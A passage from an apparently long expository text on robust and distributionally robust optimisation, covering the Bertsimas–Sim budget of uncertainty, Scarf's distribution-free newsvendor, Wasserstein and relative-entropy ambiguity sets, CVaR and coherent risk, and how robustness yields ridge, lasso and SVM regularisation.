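Here *q* is a threshold and *r*ⱼ is the amount by which *w*ⱼ exceeds it. If *q* equals the Γ-th largest harm, the expression on the right equals the sum of the Γ largest harms. The solver optimises *q* and the *r*ⱼ together with the plan, so a linear program stays linear and an integer program gains only some continuous variables and linear constraints.

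If more than Γ coefficients are wrong, the plan may still be safe, because some errors help. Suppose again that the errors are independent and symmetric, as fractions ζⱼ of their largest size, and count an error as positive if it pushes towards a violation. Let *S* contain the Γ coefficients with the largest harms, and let *w*\* be the smallest harm in *S*. A violation requires ∑*w*ⱼζⱼ to exceed the sum of the harms in *S*, which means that

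$$\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\zeta_j\;>\;\sum_{j\in S}w_j(1-\zeta_j)\;\ge\;w^*\Big(\Gamma-\sum_{j\in S}\zeta_j\Big).$$

Dividing by *w*\* and rearranging shows that a weighted sum of all *n* errors, with no weight above 1, must exceed Γ. The probability of this is at most exp(−Γ²/(2*n*)), by the bound for the ellipsoid. In the example with 100 equal weights, Γ = 30 requires a margin of 30 and gives the same bound of 1.1 per cent.

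Bertsimas and Sim also derived a sharper bound, close to the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds (Γ − 1)/√*n*. Keeping the chance of a violation below 1 per cent requires a Γ of about 24 for 100 coefficients but only about 105 for 2,000.

They tested the method on a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable selection of items without exceeding a weight limit. The problem had 200 items and a limit of 4,000. The nominal weights were between 20 and 29, and each true weight could differ from its nominal value by up to 10 per cent. The table shows some of their results.

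| Budget Γ | Bound on chance of overload | Value packed | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 5,592 | – |
| 2.8 | 44.9% | 5,585 | 0.13% |
| 14.1 | 17.6% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 82.0 | 0.0000005% | 5,408 | 3.29% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Giving up 1.54 per cent of the value reduces the chance of an overload from about one half to at most 0.57 per cent. A full box removes the remaining risk but lowers the value by almost another 4 per cent of the original. With errors of 10 per cent, the full box cuts the nominal weight that one can pack by about 9 per cent, but the value falls by less because the solver can drop the items that are worth least for their weight.

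### Ties among robust plans

Sometimes a robust plan gives up performance without gaining any protection. Suppose a saver divides money between an account that pays exactly 1 per cent interest and another that pays between 1 and 2 per cent. Every division guarantees 1 per cent, so all are optimal in the worst case, and a solver may return any of them. Yet putting everything in the second account never earns less than another division and usually earns more.

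Dan Iancu and Nikos Trichakis, in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, call a robust optimum *Pareto robustly optimal* if no other feasible plan does at least as well for all data in the uncertainty set and better for some. This is close to Wald's idea of an admissible rule, applied to the plans with the best worst case. With their methods, checking this property and finding such plans is computationally no harder than solving the original robust problem.

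For a linear objective with uncertain coefficients, one can solve a second problem that selects, from all plans with the best worst-case result, one that does best at some interior point of the uncertainty set, such as the nominal data. No other plan can then be at least as good everywhere on the set and better somewhere. If one were, its advantage would be a linear function of the data that is never negative on the set. Such a function on a convex set can be zero at an interior point only if it is zero on the whole set. The other plan would therefore be better at the chosen point, which contradicts the choice.

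Iancu and Trichakis found worthwhile gains in numerical experiments on portfolios, inventories and project management. INFORMS's *Dan Iancu and Nikos Trichakis*, a prize citation from the professional society for operations research, describes the improvement as coming "at no extra cost or downside". This is true of the worst case, which stays the same by construction, but for some data the new plan may do worse than the solver's original choice. The second step also brings no gain if there is only one robust optimum. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to problems in which some decisions can be made after the data are known.

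### Who vouches for the set?

The usual objection is that a guarantee is only as good as the uncertainty set it assumes. A plan that is safe for errors of 0.1 per cent may fail at 0.2 per cent, and solving the optimisation problem does not help determine which figure is right. In the NETLIB study, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had to assume both the size of the errors and which coefficients had them.

One answer is to let data determine the set. Sagnol (2017), in *Convex Optimization*, suggests using a reasonable confidence region for the uncertain quantities, and observes that the resulting plans also generally perform quite well on average. In a simple version, the planner uses some past observations to fix the shape of the set, then enlarges it until it contains 99 others. If the next observation comes independently from the same source, it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of falling outside the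 set, whatever the form of the distribution. As in the coin example, the drawback is that a set that contains the data may be much larger than the constraint requires.

Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that specifying an uncertainty set is often more realistic than estimating a probability distribution, which can take an astronomical number of observations when there are many uncertain quantities. But in a one-off problem like PILOT4, there may be no past observations, so the set has to come from a judgement about how accurate the measurements are.

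They also question what a probability guarantee means to someone who faces a risk only once. A regular lottery player takes part in hundreds of draws and can expect the frequencies to even out, but a saver has only one pension. The same doubt applies to an ellipsoid or a budget whose size is set by a violation probability. The box avoids it if the limits on the individual errors are right, but usually gives a worse objective value.

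When protection sacrifices little performance, the planner can answer the objection by declaring a larger set than seems necessary. Solving the problem for several sizes, as Bertsimas and Sim did, shows how much performance each one sacrifices. Plans can also remain safe under errors outside their declared set. The robust antennas allowed for errors of 0.1 per cent, but with random errors of 2 per cent the ellipsoidal design's unwanted response was still at most 0.071, and it violated the other requirements by no more than 0.009. The box design did not violate them at all. However, these were random trials of a single antenna, and the optimisation gave no guarantee for errors that large.

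Past data are a poor guide if the source of the errors changes, for example because a supplier switches to a new material or an instrument drifts. Even when the source is stable, a small sample leaves its distribution uncertain, so the planner may prefer to specify a set of distributions rather than a single one.

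## What if the probability distribution itself is uncertain?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a declared *ambiguity set* 𝒫. If ℓ(*x*, *z*) is the loss from decision *x* when the uncertain quantity *Z* turns out to be *z*, the problem is

$$\min_x\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E_P[\ell(x,Z)].$$

As with Gilboa and Schmeidler's sets of priors, there are two extremes: DRO becomes ordinary averaging if 𝒫 contains a single distribution, and robust optimisation, the pure worst case, if it contains all distributions. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that DRO covers the cases in between. How cautious it is depends on whether the modeller defines 𝒫 by a few averages or by how far its distributions may be from past data, and on how large that distance may be.

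### Scarf's stock problem

The economist Herbert Scarf solved an early problem of this kind in 1958. A shop buys a product for *c* per unit, sells it for *p*, and throws away whatever is left. It must choose an order quantity *q* before it knows the demand *D*. A shop that knows the distribution of demand should order the quantity for which P(*D* ≤ *q*) = (*p* − *c*)/*p*, because the expected revenue from any further unit is less than its cost. Scarf assumed that the shop knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand.

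Sales equal demand minus unmet demand, (*D* − *q*)⁺, which is *D* − *q* if that is positive and zero otherwise. The expected profit is therefore

$$p\mu-cq-p\,\mathbb E[(D-q)^+],$$

and only the last term depends on the shape of the distribution. Guillermo Gallego and Ilkyeong Moon gave a very compact proof of Scarf's rule in *The distribution free newsboy problem* (1993). The bound on unmet demand follows from writing (*D* − *q*)⁺ as half of |*D* − *q*| + (*D* − *q*). The average of |*D* − *q*| is at most the square root of the average of (*D* − *q*)², which is $s=\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}$. Hence

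$$\mathbb E[(D-q)^+]\;\le\;\tfrac12\big(s-(q-\mu)\big).$$

The two sides are equal if demand is always the same distance from *q*. The worst distribution therefore has only two possible values, *q* − *s* and *q* + *s*, with probabilities that make the mean equal to μ. Putting the bound into the profit and setting the derivative to zero gives (*q* − μ)/*s* = (*p* − 2*c*)/*p*, and solving for *q* gives

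$$q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}}-\sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right).$$

The shop orders more than the mean demand if the profit on a sold unit exceeds the loss on an unsold one, and less if the profit is smaller than the loss, as *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) notes.

With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20, a price of 4 and a cost of 1, the robust order is about 111.5. If demand were normally distributed, the best order would be 113.5. Under normal demand, the robust order lowers expected profit only from 274.58 to 274.46, but it also raises worst-case expected profit only from 265.24 to 265.36.

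The two orders differ much more when running out is expensive. At a price of 100, the robust order is 198.5 and the normal one is 146.5. The robust order's expected profit is about 45 lower than the normal order's 9,847 under normal demand, and about 53 higher in the worst case.

Scarf's formula also needs a correction when demand varies a lot, because demand cannot be negative. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (Das, Dhara and Natarajan, 2018) gives the full solution. If (*p* − *c*)/*p* is below σ²/(μ² + σ²), the shop should order nothing. For example, if the mean and standard deviation are both 100, the cost is 1 and the price is 1.6, the robust shop orders nothing because demand could be zero half the time. A shop that knew demand to be exponentially distributed, with the same mean and standard deviation, would order 47 units and expect a profit of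 about 13.

Critics of the model object that the worst distribution is unrealistic. In the example with a price of 4, it makes demand 88.5 with probability ¾ and 134.6 with probability ¼, and no shop expects that. Das and colleagues reply that the order matters in practice, not the distribution behind it. They show that the same order is optimal under a single, smoother distribution, which is the same at every price. Apart from a correction near zero, it is

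$$P(D\le w)=\frac12\left(1+\frac{w-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+(w-\mu)^2}}\right).$$

This is a Student *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom, and its variance is infinite. A shop that follows Scarf's rule therefore orders as if very large demands were much more common than a normal distribution implies. In Das and colleagues' experiments with high service levels, robust orders beat those designed for exponential or lognormal demand once a small share of demand came from a heavy-tailed distribution.

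### Sets defined by averages

Scarf's ambiguity set is a *moment set*, one that restricts the averages of certain functions of *Z*, such as *Z* itself and *Z*². Some classical inequalities solve DRO problems over such sets. If a shop knows only that mean demand is 100, the probability that demand reaches 200 could be as high as one half, by Markov's inequality. The worst distribution puts half the probability on 0 and half on 200. If the shop also knows that the standard deviation is 20, the probability that demand is at least 100 away from its mean is at most 4 per cent, by Chebyshev's inequality.

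For other losses there is a general method. Look for a parabola that lies on or above the loss at every *z*. Its expected value depends only on the mean and variance, so it is the same for every distribution in the set, and it is an upper limit on the expected loss. Under mild conditions the lowest such limit is exact:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E_P[\ell(Z)]=\min_{a,b,k}\big\{a+b\mu+k(\mu^2+\sigma^2):\;a+bz+kz^2\ge\ell(z)\text{ for all }z\big\}.$$

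In Scarf's problem the best parabola is (*z* − *q* + *s*)²/(4*s*). It touches the graph of unmet demand at *q* − *s* and *q* + *s* and lies above it everywhere else. A distribution with any probability elsewhere would have an expected loss below the limit, so the worst distribution has just two points. *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints* (2013) recounts that Scarf proved his result with a matching parabola and distribution of this kind. The right-hand side of the equation is a robust optimisation problem with *z* as the uncertain data, so the methods for infinitely many constraints apply to it.

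In practice the mean and variance are themselves estimates. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye, whose 2010 paper popularised the name DRO, allowed for this. Given a sample mean μ̂ and a sample covariance matrix Σ̂, their set contains every distribution that satisfies

$$(\mathbb E_P[Z]-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb E_P[Z]-\hat\mu)\le\gamma_1,\qquad \mathbb E_P[(Z-\hat\mu)(Z-\hat\mu)^\top]\preceq\gamma_2\hat\Sigma.$$

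The first condition keeps the true mean inside an ellipsoid around the sample mean. The second limits the average squared distance from μ̂ in each direction to γ₂ times the sample variance in that direction. Delage and Ye showed how to choose γ₁ and γ₂ so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence.

Moment sets contain implausible distributions even when the sample is enormous, because distributions of very different shapes can have the same mean and covariance. Restricting higher moments as well would exclude some of these distributions but generally makes the problem NP-hard, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024).

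### Reweighting the data

Another way to build the set is to start from the *empirical distribution* P̂, which puts probability 1/*n* on each of *n* observations, and to include every distribution close to it. One measure of closeness is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Hansen and Sargent used as a penalty. Here it becomes a limit, *D*(*P*‖P̂) ≤ *r*. The divergence is infinite if *P* gives any probability to an outcome that isn't in the data. The set therefore contains only reweighted versions of the data, with weights *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ that satisfy

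$$\sum_i p_i\ln(np_i)\le r.$$

Hansen and Sargent's formula leads directly to the dual. For any θ > 0 it implies that the expected loss under *P* is at most θ*D*(*P*‖P̂) plus θ times the logarithm of the average of exp(ℓᵢ/θ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on observation *i*. For every *P* in the set, the first term is at most θ*r*. Choosing the θ that makes this limit lowest turns it into an equality:

$$\max_{D(P\|\hat P)\le r}\mathbb E_P[\ell]=\min_{\theta>0}\Big\{\theta r+\theta\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\theta}\Big)\Big\}.$$

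Nature's problem has *n* unknown weights, but its dual has only one unknown, θ. The worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/θ), so they grow exponentially with the loss ℓᵢ.

Suppose the shop has 100 units in stock, and demand on five past days was 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. If the loss is the unmet demand, the five losses are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 20, with an average of 6. With *r* = 0.1, the worst weights are about 13 per cent for each of the three days without a shortage, 22 per cent for the fourth day and 38 per cent for the fifth. These weights raise the expected loss to 9.7. No radius can raise it above 20, the largest loss in the data.

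Some other divergences do let Nature put probability on unseen outcomes. *Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. With a radius of *r*, Nature can move probability *r* from the outcomes with the smallest losses to the worst outcome the modeller considers possible, even if it has never occurred. Modellers often add a condition that restricts Nature to the observed outcomes.

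Simply capping the weights gives a more familiar quantity. Let each *pᵢ* be at most 1/(α*n*), where α is a share between 0 and 1. Nature then spreads its weight evenly over the worst share α of the losses. The result is the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average of that worst share. With α = 0.4 in the example, it is the average of 10 and 20, which is 15. The dual that Bertsimas and Sim used for their budget of errors, with Γ = α*n*, gives

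$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i(\ell_i-t)^+\Big\}.$$

Here *t* is a threshold, and only losses above it contribute to the sum. One can therefore minimise CVaR by optimising *t* and the decision together. CVaR is also an upper bound on the average loss of any subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the data, even if nobody has labelled that subgroup. Giving equal weight to the subgroup's members and none to the rest of the data satisfies the cap on weights, so the subgroup's average loss cannot exceed the worst case.

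### Moving the data

A demand of 125 may be quite likely when the shop has already seen 120, yet every reweighted distribution gives it zero probability. The *Wasserstein distance* takes account of how far apart outcomes are. Think of each distribution as a pile of sand. The distance is the lowest cost of reshaping one pile into the other, when moving sand from *ẑ* to *z* costs *d*(*z*, *ẑ*)ᵖ per unit:

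$$W_p(P,\hat P)=\Big(\min_{\text{plans}}\mathbb E\big[d(Z,\hat Z)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

A plan specifies how much sand goes from each origin to each destination. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within distance *r* of the data.

Its dual uses the same idea of putting a price on Nature's freedom. Charge Nature λ for every unit of transport cost. For each observation *zᵢ*, Nature then picks the destination where the loss minus the charge is highest. Since the whole plan can cost at most *r*ᵖ, Nature pays no more than λ*r*ᵖ in charges, and adding this amount back gives an upper limit on the expected loss. The lowest such limit is exact:

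$$\max_{W_p(P,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb E_P[\ell(Z)]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r^p+\frac1n\sum_i\max_z\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(z,z_i)^p\big]\Big\}.$$

Georg Pflug and David Wozabal first studied these sets in 2007, for portfolios. Early methods for continuous outcomes led to non-convex problems. In 2018 Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn, and separately Chaoyue Zhao and Yongpei Guan, proved the duality needed to rewrite many of these problems exactly as convex programs of finite size. Jose Blanchet and Karthyek Murthy then extended the duality to far more general spaces of outcomes, as did Rui Gao and Anton Kleywegt.

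In the shop's case with *p* = 1, one extra unit of demand adds at most one unit of loss. If λ is below 1, Nature can make the second term arbitrarily large by moving demand upwards. If λ is 1 or more, moving demand cannot increase the second term, which equals the average loss of 6. The best λ is therefore 1, and the worst-case loss is 6 + *r*. With *r* = 5, Nature can reach a loss of 11 by moving the demand of 120 to 145, which uses the whole budget because 25/5 = 5.

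If *p* = 2, each move counts by the square of its length, so Nature makes several shorter moves. As *p* grows without limit, the constraint becomes that no observation may move by more than *r*. Adversarial training uses this form of worst case, altering each input to a neural network by a limited amount. The table compares the sets for the same five days and a stock of 100.

| Ambiguity set | A worst distribution of demand | Expected loss |
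|---|---|---|
| The data alone | ⅕ each on 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 | 6.0 |
| Same mean and variance as the data | ½ each on 85.9, 114.1 | 7.1 |
| Relative entropy at most 0.1 | 13% each on 80, 90, 100; 22% on 110; 38% on 120 | 9.7 |
| No weight above ½ (CVaR, α = 0.4) | ½ each on 110, 120 | 15.0 |
| Wasserstein, *p* = 1, *r* = 5 | ⅕ each on 80, 90, 100, 110, 145 | 11.0 |
| Wasserstein, *p* = 2, *r* = 5 | ⅕ each on 80, 90, 106.5, 116.5, 126.5 | 9.9 |
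| Each observation moves by at most 5 | ⅕ each on 80, 90, 105, 115, 125 | 9.0 |

The radii have different units, so the last column doesn't rank the sets by how cautious they are.

For someone training a model, the choice between reweighting examples and moving them matters more than the exact formula. If a large neural network fits its training data so well that its loss is close to zero on every example, reweighting changes almost nothing, because any weighted average of numbers near zero is also near zero. Moving the examples can still reveal large losses, since the network may fail on inputs that differ only slightly from the training examples.

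But small moves give little protection if the mix of cases changes. Suppose 95 per cent of the examples in a data set come from one group and 5 per cent from another, and the groups are 10 units apart. To make the shares equal, 45 per cent of the examples must move 10 units, so a Wasserstein set with *p* = 1 needs a radius of at least 4.5 to include the new mix. That set also includes every way of moving all the examples by 4.5 units, many of which may be absurd. Reweighting produces the new mix with a relative entropy of only about 0.83, and without adding new examples.

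The modeller can also choose which parts of the data Nature may change. In a classification problem, assigning an infinite transport cost to label changes lets Nature alter a photograph of a cat but not relabel it as a dog.

### The link to risk aversion

CVaR began as a measure of financial risk, and bankers who use it may trust their probabilities completely. Its appearance as a worst case over distributions is an example of a general equivalence. Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed in 1999 that a sensible measure ρ of the risk of a loss *L* should meet four conditions, and called such measures *coherent*:

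- If *L* is at least as large as *L*′ in every state, then ρ(*L*) is at least ρ(*L*′).
- Adding a fixed amount to the loss adds the same amount to its risk.
- Multiplying the loss by a positive number multiplies its risk by that number.
- The risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

The largest expected loss over any set of distributions meets all four conditions. It meets the last because Nature has to pick one distribution for both losses together but could pick a different one for each loss taken alone. Conversely, Artzner and colleagues and Delbaen proved that, under a mild continuity condition, every coherent measure is the largest expected loss over some set of distributions. This result closely resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, in which certainty independence corresponds to the second and third conditions and uncertainty aversion to the fourth.

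*Value-at-risk*, a common measure, fails the test. It is the smallest loss that a portfolio exceeds with at most a given probability. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 4 per cent chance of losing 100. At the 5 per cent level, each loan alone has a value-at-risk of 0. The chance that at least one loses 100 is 7.8 per cent, so the pair has a value-at-risk of 100, and spreading money over two loans appears to create risk. The CVaR of the worst 5 per cent is 80 for each loan and about 103 for the pair, well below the sum of 160.

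Because of this equivalence, a banker who dislikes large losses and one who distrusts the data may solve exactly the same problem. They should react differently to new data, however, because a larger sample gives the second banker a reason to shrink the ambiguity set but doesn't change how much the first dislikes large losses.

### Corrupted data and a changed future

Statisticians used the word "robust" for a different problem before DRO had its name. In 1964 Peter Huber studied data that come from the mixture

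$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon H,$$

where *P* is the distribution of interest and *H* is an arbitrary source of contamination, such as typing errors or faulty instruments. The mixture has the same form as the set of priors behind the restricted Bayes rule. But Huber's statistician wants to learn about *P* and has to keep *H* from distorting the estimate. A median does this better than a mean, because one absurd value barely moves it.

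Distributionally robust optimisation and robust statistics treat outliers in opposite ways. Suppose a clerk typed 1,200 instead of 120 in the shop's records, so that the five losses are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 1,100. If no observation may have a weight above ¼, the worst distribution gives no weight to one of the days without a shortage, and the expected loss is 277.5. A robust statistician would discard the absurd entry and average the other four losses, which gives 2.5. The average with the correct entry is 6, so discarding the error gives a far better answer here. But if 1,200 people really had come that day, discarding the entry would have hidden a real loss of 1,100.

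Huber's methods guard against data that were corrupted before the decision-maker saw them, whereas DRO guards against future data that differ from the observed data. Kuhn and colleagues describe a formal link between the two. Replacing the worst distribution in the ambiguity set with the best one gives an "optimistic" problem that reproduces many of the estimators of robust statistics. Using the best distribution amounts to giving less weight to observations that fit badly, on the assumption that they are probably errors.

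When the data are corrupted and the future distribution may also differ, applying DRO directly can make matters worse, because DRO gives more weight to examples with high losses and mislabelled examples tend to have them. Cleaning the data first avoids this, but it may also remove the rare cases that DRO is meant to protect.

### Choosing the radius

The usual guarantee is that if an ambiguity set built from the sample contains the true distribution with 95 per cent confidence, then with the same confidence the true expected loss is at most the worst-case value for all decisions at once. A guarantee for one decision fixed in advance would not be enough, because the decision with the lowest average loss in a sample often has a higher true expected loss than that average, a problem known as the *optimiser's curse*.

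Theorems about how quickly samples approach the distribution that produced them can give a suitable radius for a Wasserstein set. With many variables the radius has to be large, because the distance between a sample of *n* points and a typical continuous distribution shrinks slowly. In *d* > 2 dimensions, it shrinks only in proportion to *n* to the power −1/*d*. In ten dimensions, halving the distance takes about a thousand times as much data.

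As in the earlier example of 100 random errors, the guarantee can hold even if the set does not contain the truth. A relative-entropy set around the data never contains a continuous distribution, since it includes only outcomes already seen. Its worst-case loss can still exceed the true expected loss, and only this matters. For small *r*, the dual implies that the worst case is approximately

$$\text{average loss}+\sqrt{2r}\times\text{standard deviation of the loss}.$$

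In the shop's example this gives 9.6, close to the exact 9.7. The standard 95 per cent upper confidence limit for an average is the sample average plus 1.645 standard deviations divided by √*n*. The approximation equals this limit if *r* = 1.645²/(2*n*), or about 1.35/*n*, which is 0.0135 for 100 observations. Kuhn and colleagues cite a stronger result by Henry Lam for sets based on the reverse divergence, *D*(P̂‖*P*). If the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, the worst-case loss over such a set is the least conservative valid confidence limit in large samples. This applies to the loss of a given decision, and searching over a rich class of decisions can require a larger radius.

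A common practical alternative is to try several radii and keep the one whose decisions do best on held-out data. This often works well, but the formal guarantee no longer holds unless one checks the chosen decision on fresh data.

These methods protect only against sampling error, so the radius they give shrinks to zero as the sample grows. If customers' habits may change, the radius should stay above zero however large the sample is. One can base it on how far the distribution shifted between earlier years, but this assumes that the next shift will be no larger.

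A drawback of enlarging the radius for safety is that the decision eventually stops depending on the data. Pflug, Alois Pichler and Wozabal proved this for investors who guard against a Wasserstein set of possible return distributions. As the radius grows without limit, the best portfolio approaches an equal split among all available assets, whatever their past returns.

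## When is guarding against the worst case the same as regularisation?

Regularisation means adding a penalty on the size of a model's weights to its training loss. A model with many weights can fit its training examples very closely, including any errors in them, and then do badly on new ones. The penalty discourages the large weights that such a fit often needs. For several standard penalties, the ordinary loss plus the penalty equals the worst-case loss over some uncertainty set. The set differs from penalty to penalty, and some of the equalities hold only under further conditions. Such results helped bring robust optimisation into machine learning.

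### Least squares with errors in the data

Linear regression predicts a target as a weighted sum of features. Let each row of a matrix *A* hold the features of one example, *b* hold the targets, and *x* hold the weights. Ordinary least squares chooses *x* to minimise the length of the residual, ‖*Ax* − *b*‖. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) assumed that *A* and *b* contain unknown but bounded errors, and minimised the largest residual that these errors could cause.

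Suppose the squares of all the errors in *A* and *b* add up to at most ρ². The residual with errors is

$$(A+\Delta A)x-(b+\Delta b)=(Ax-b)+[\Delta A\;\;\Delta b]\begin{pmatrix}x\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last term has a length of at most ρ times the length of the vector (*x*, −1), which is √(‖*x*‖² + 1). Nature can reach this limit and also make the term point in the same direction as *Ax* − *b*, so that the two lengths add up. The worst case is therefore

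$$\|Ax-b\|+\rho\sqrt{\|x\|^2+1}.$$

For example, suppose one case has features (1, 1) and target 2, and another has features (1, 1.01) and target 2.1. The weights −8 and 10 fit both exactly, but with ρ = 0.01 their worst-case residual is 0.01 × √165, or about 0.128. The weights 1 and 1 miss the second target by 0.09, but their worst-case residual is smaller, at 0.09 + 0.01 × √3, or about 0.107.

The method is closely related to Tikhonov regularisation, also called ridge regression, which minimises ‖*Ax* − *b*‖² + μ‖*x*‖². Setting the derivative of the worst case to zero shows that, unless the fit is perfect, the robust solution is the ridge solution for

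$$\mu=\frac{\rho\,\|Ax-b\|}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2+1}}.$$

El Ghaoui and Lebret saw this as a rigorous way to set μ, which practitioners often choose by trial and error. But it requires knowing ρ, and the size of the data errors may be just as hard to determine.

### A limit for each feature

The lasso is a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, identified the errors that this penalty guards against. Let the column of *A* that holds feature *j* shift by any vector of length at most *c*ⱼ, whatever happens to the other columns. In the worst case every shift lengthens the residual in its existing direction, and feature *j* adds *c*ⱼ|*x*ⱼ|:

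$$\max_{\|\delta_j\|\le c_j}\|b-(A+\Delta A)x\|=\|b-Ax\|+\sum_j c_j|x_j|.$$

Here δⱼ is column *j* of Δ*A*. With equal limits this is the lasso, except that the usual version squares the residual. Squaring only changes which penalty coefficient produces a given solution.

This also explains why some weights are exactly zero. A feature can reduce the residual only through the part of its column that lies along the residual. If that part is shorter than *c*ⱼ, Nature can cancel it, and the feature's weight at the robust solution is zero. Bertsimas and colleagues describe the lasso's sparsity as a consequence of robustness. El Ghaoui and Lebret's penalty does not have this effect, because it is nearly flat when all the weights are close to zero.

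Other limits on the errors give other penalties. According to *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014), the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, guards against a separate shift in each feature plus a shift in the whole matrix. Xu and colleagues showed that every penalty based on a norm (a measure of a vector's size) has a matching set of possible errors, so the match by itself is no evidence that a penalty suits a particular problem. One has to know something about the errors. For instance, the lasso's set is plausible when each feature comes from its own noisy instrument.

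*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a textbook, still presents the lasso this way and describes robust solutions as having strong guarantees in noisy environments. The guarantee covers the training loss of the chosen weights, but the weights themselves may be fragile. Xu and colleagues also proved that a method that favours sparse solutions cannot be *stable*. A stable method's output changes little when one training example is removed.

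### How far a classifier's margin can fall

A linear classifier computes *w*ᵀ*z* + *w*₀ for an input *z* and predicts class +1 or −1 from the sign. If the true class is *y*, the *margin* is *y*(*w*ᵀ*z* + *w*₀), which is positive when the prediction is correct. Suppose each coordinate of the input may shift by up to ε. As with the box in robust linear programming, the worst shift moves every coordinate in the harmful direction, and the margin falls by

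$$\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|=\varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

With *w* = (3, 4) and each coordinate of the input free to shift by up to ε = 0.1, the margin can fall by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. A correctly classified input with a margin of 0.6 could therefore be misclassified. If the shift's overall length is limited to 0.1 instead, the margin can fall by only 0.1 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.5. Bertsimas and colleagues show that, for linear constraints in general, limiting the errors in one norm produces a penalty in its *dual norm*, which measures the most that an error of size 1 can change the result. A deep network's output is not linear in its input, so for deep networks the calculation is only an approximation for small shifts.

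### Support vector machines and a shared budget

A support vector machine is a classifier trained on the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a penalty *c*‖*w*‖ or its square. The hinge loss is zero for any example with a margin of at least 1. If every example may shift by up to ε, its worst-case loss is max(0, 1 − margin + ε‖*w*‖). This differs from adding a penalty, because examples with large enough margins still have zero loss.

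Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, recovered the usual penalty by letting all *m* training examples share one budget. If the lengths of their shifts add up to at most *c*, and no linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly, then

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i\text{hinge}_i(z_i-\delta_i)=\sum_i\text{hinge}_i(z_i)+c\|w\|.$$

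The left side cannot exceed the right, because a hinge loss rises by at most ‖*w*‖ per unit of shift. Nature reaches this limit by using the entire budget to shift one misclassified example, whose loss rises at the full rate. Such an example always exists if the classes are not separable.

With separable classes the equality can fail. Suppose every margin is 3, ‖*w*‖ = 1 and *c* = 1. No shift can bring a margin below 2, so the worst-case loss is zero, but the penalty is 1. This matters in practice, since the Gaussian kernel, a popular device for drawing curved boundaries, always makes the training data separable. The penalty is then only an upper bound on the worst case. (A Wasserstein set with *p* = 1 doesn't need the condition, because it lets Nature move a tiny share of an example's weight very far.)

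The shared budget keeps the penalty moderate. If each of the *m* examples could shift by *c* on its own, the shifts could total *mc*, and the penalty coefficient could be up to *m* times as large. Xu and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that, when the noise was neutral instead of adversarial, ordinary regularised classifiers often did better than classifiers that guarded against a separate shift in each example. An ellipsoidal uncertainty set often works better than a box-shaped one for the same reason.

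They suggest estimating the budget by treating one half of the training data as a disturbed copy of the other. The same idea gives a new proof that support vector machines generalise. With enough data, almost every test example has a training example of the same class nearby, so the test set is a slightly shifted training set. But the number of small regions the data must fill grows exponentially with the number of features, so the proof offers little assurance about small samples with many features.

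### Knowing only means and covariances

The talk *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems* (El Ghaoui, October 2002) presented robust optimisation to specialists as a source of classification methods. *Minimax Probability Machine* (Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues) described one of these methods, the *minimax probability machine*, and *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) is a longer version of that paper. The method assumes that the mean and covariance matrix of each class are known, as Scarf did for demand, and seeks the straight boundary with the lowest worst-case error rate.

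If a class mean lies *d* standard deviations from the boundary, on the correct side, then at most a share 1/(1 + *d*²) of that class can fall on the wrong side. The best boundary makes *d* equal for both classes and as large as possible. Writing μ₁, μ₂ for the means and Σ₁, Σ₂ for the covariance matrices, its value is

$$d^*=\max_w\frac{w^\top(\mu_1-\mu_2)}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_1w}+\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_2w}},$$

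which a second-order cone program can compute.

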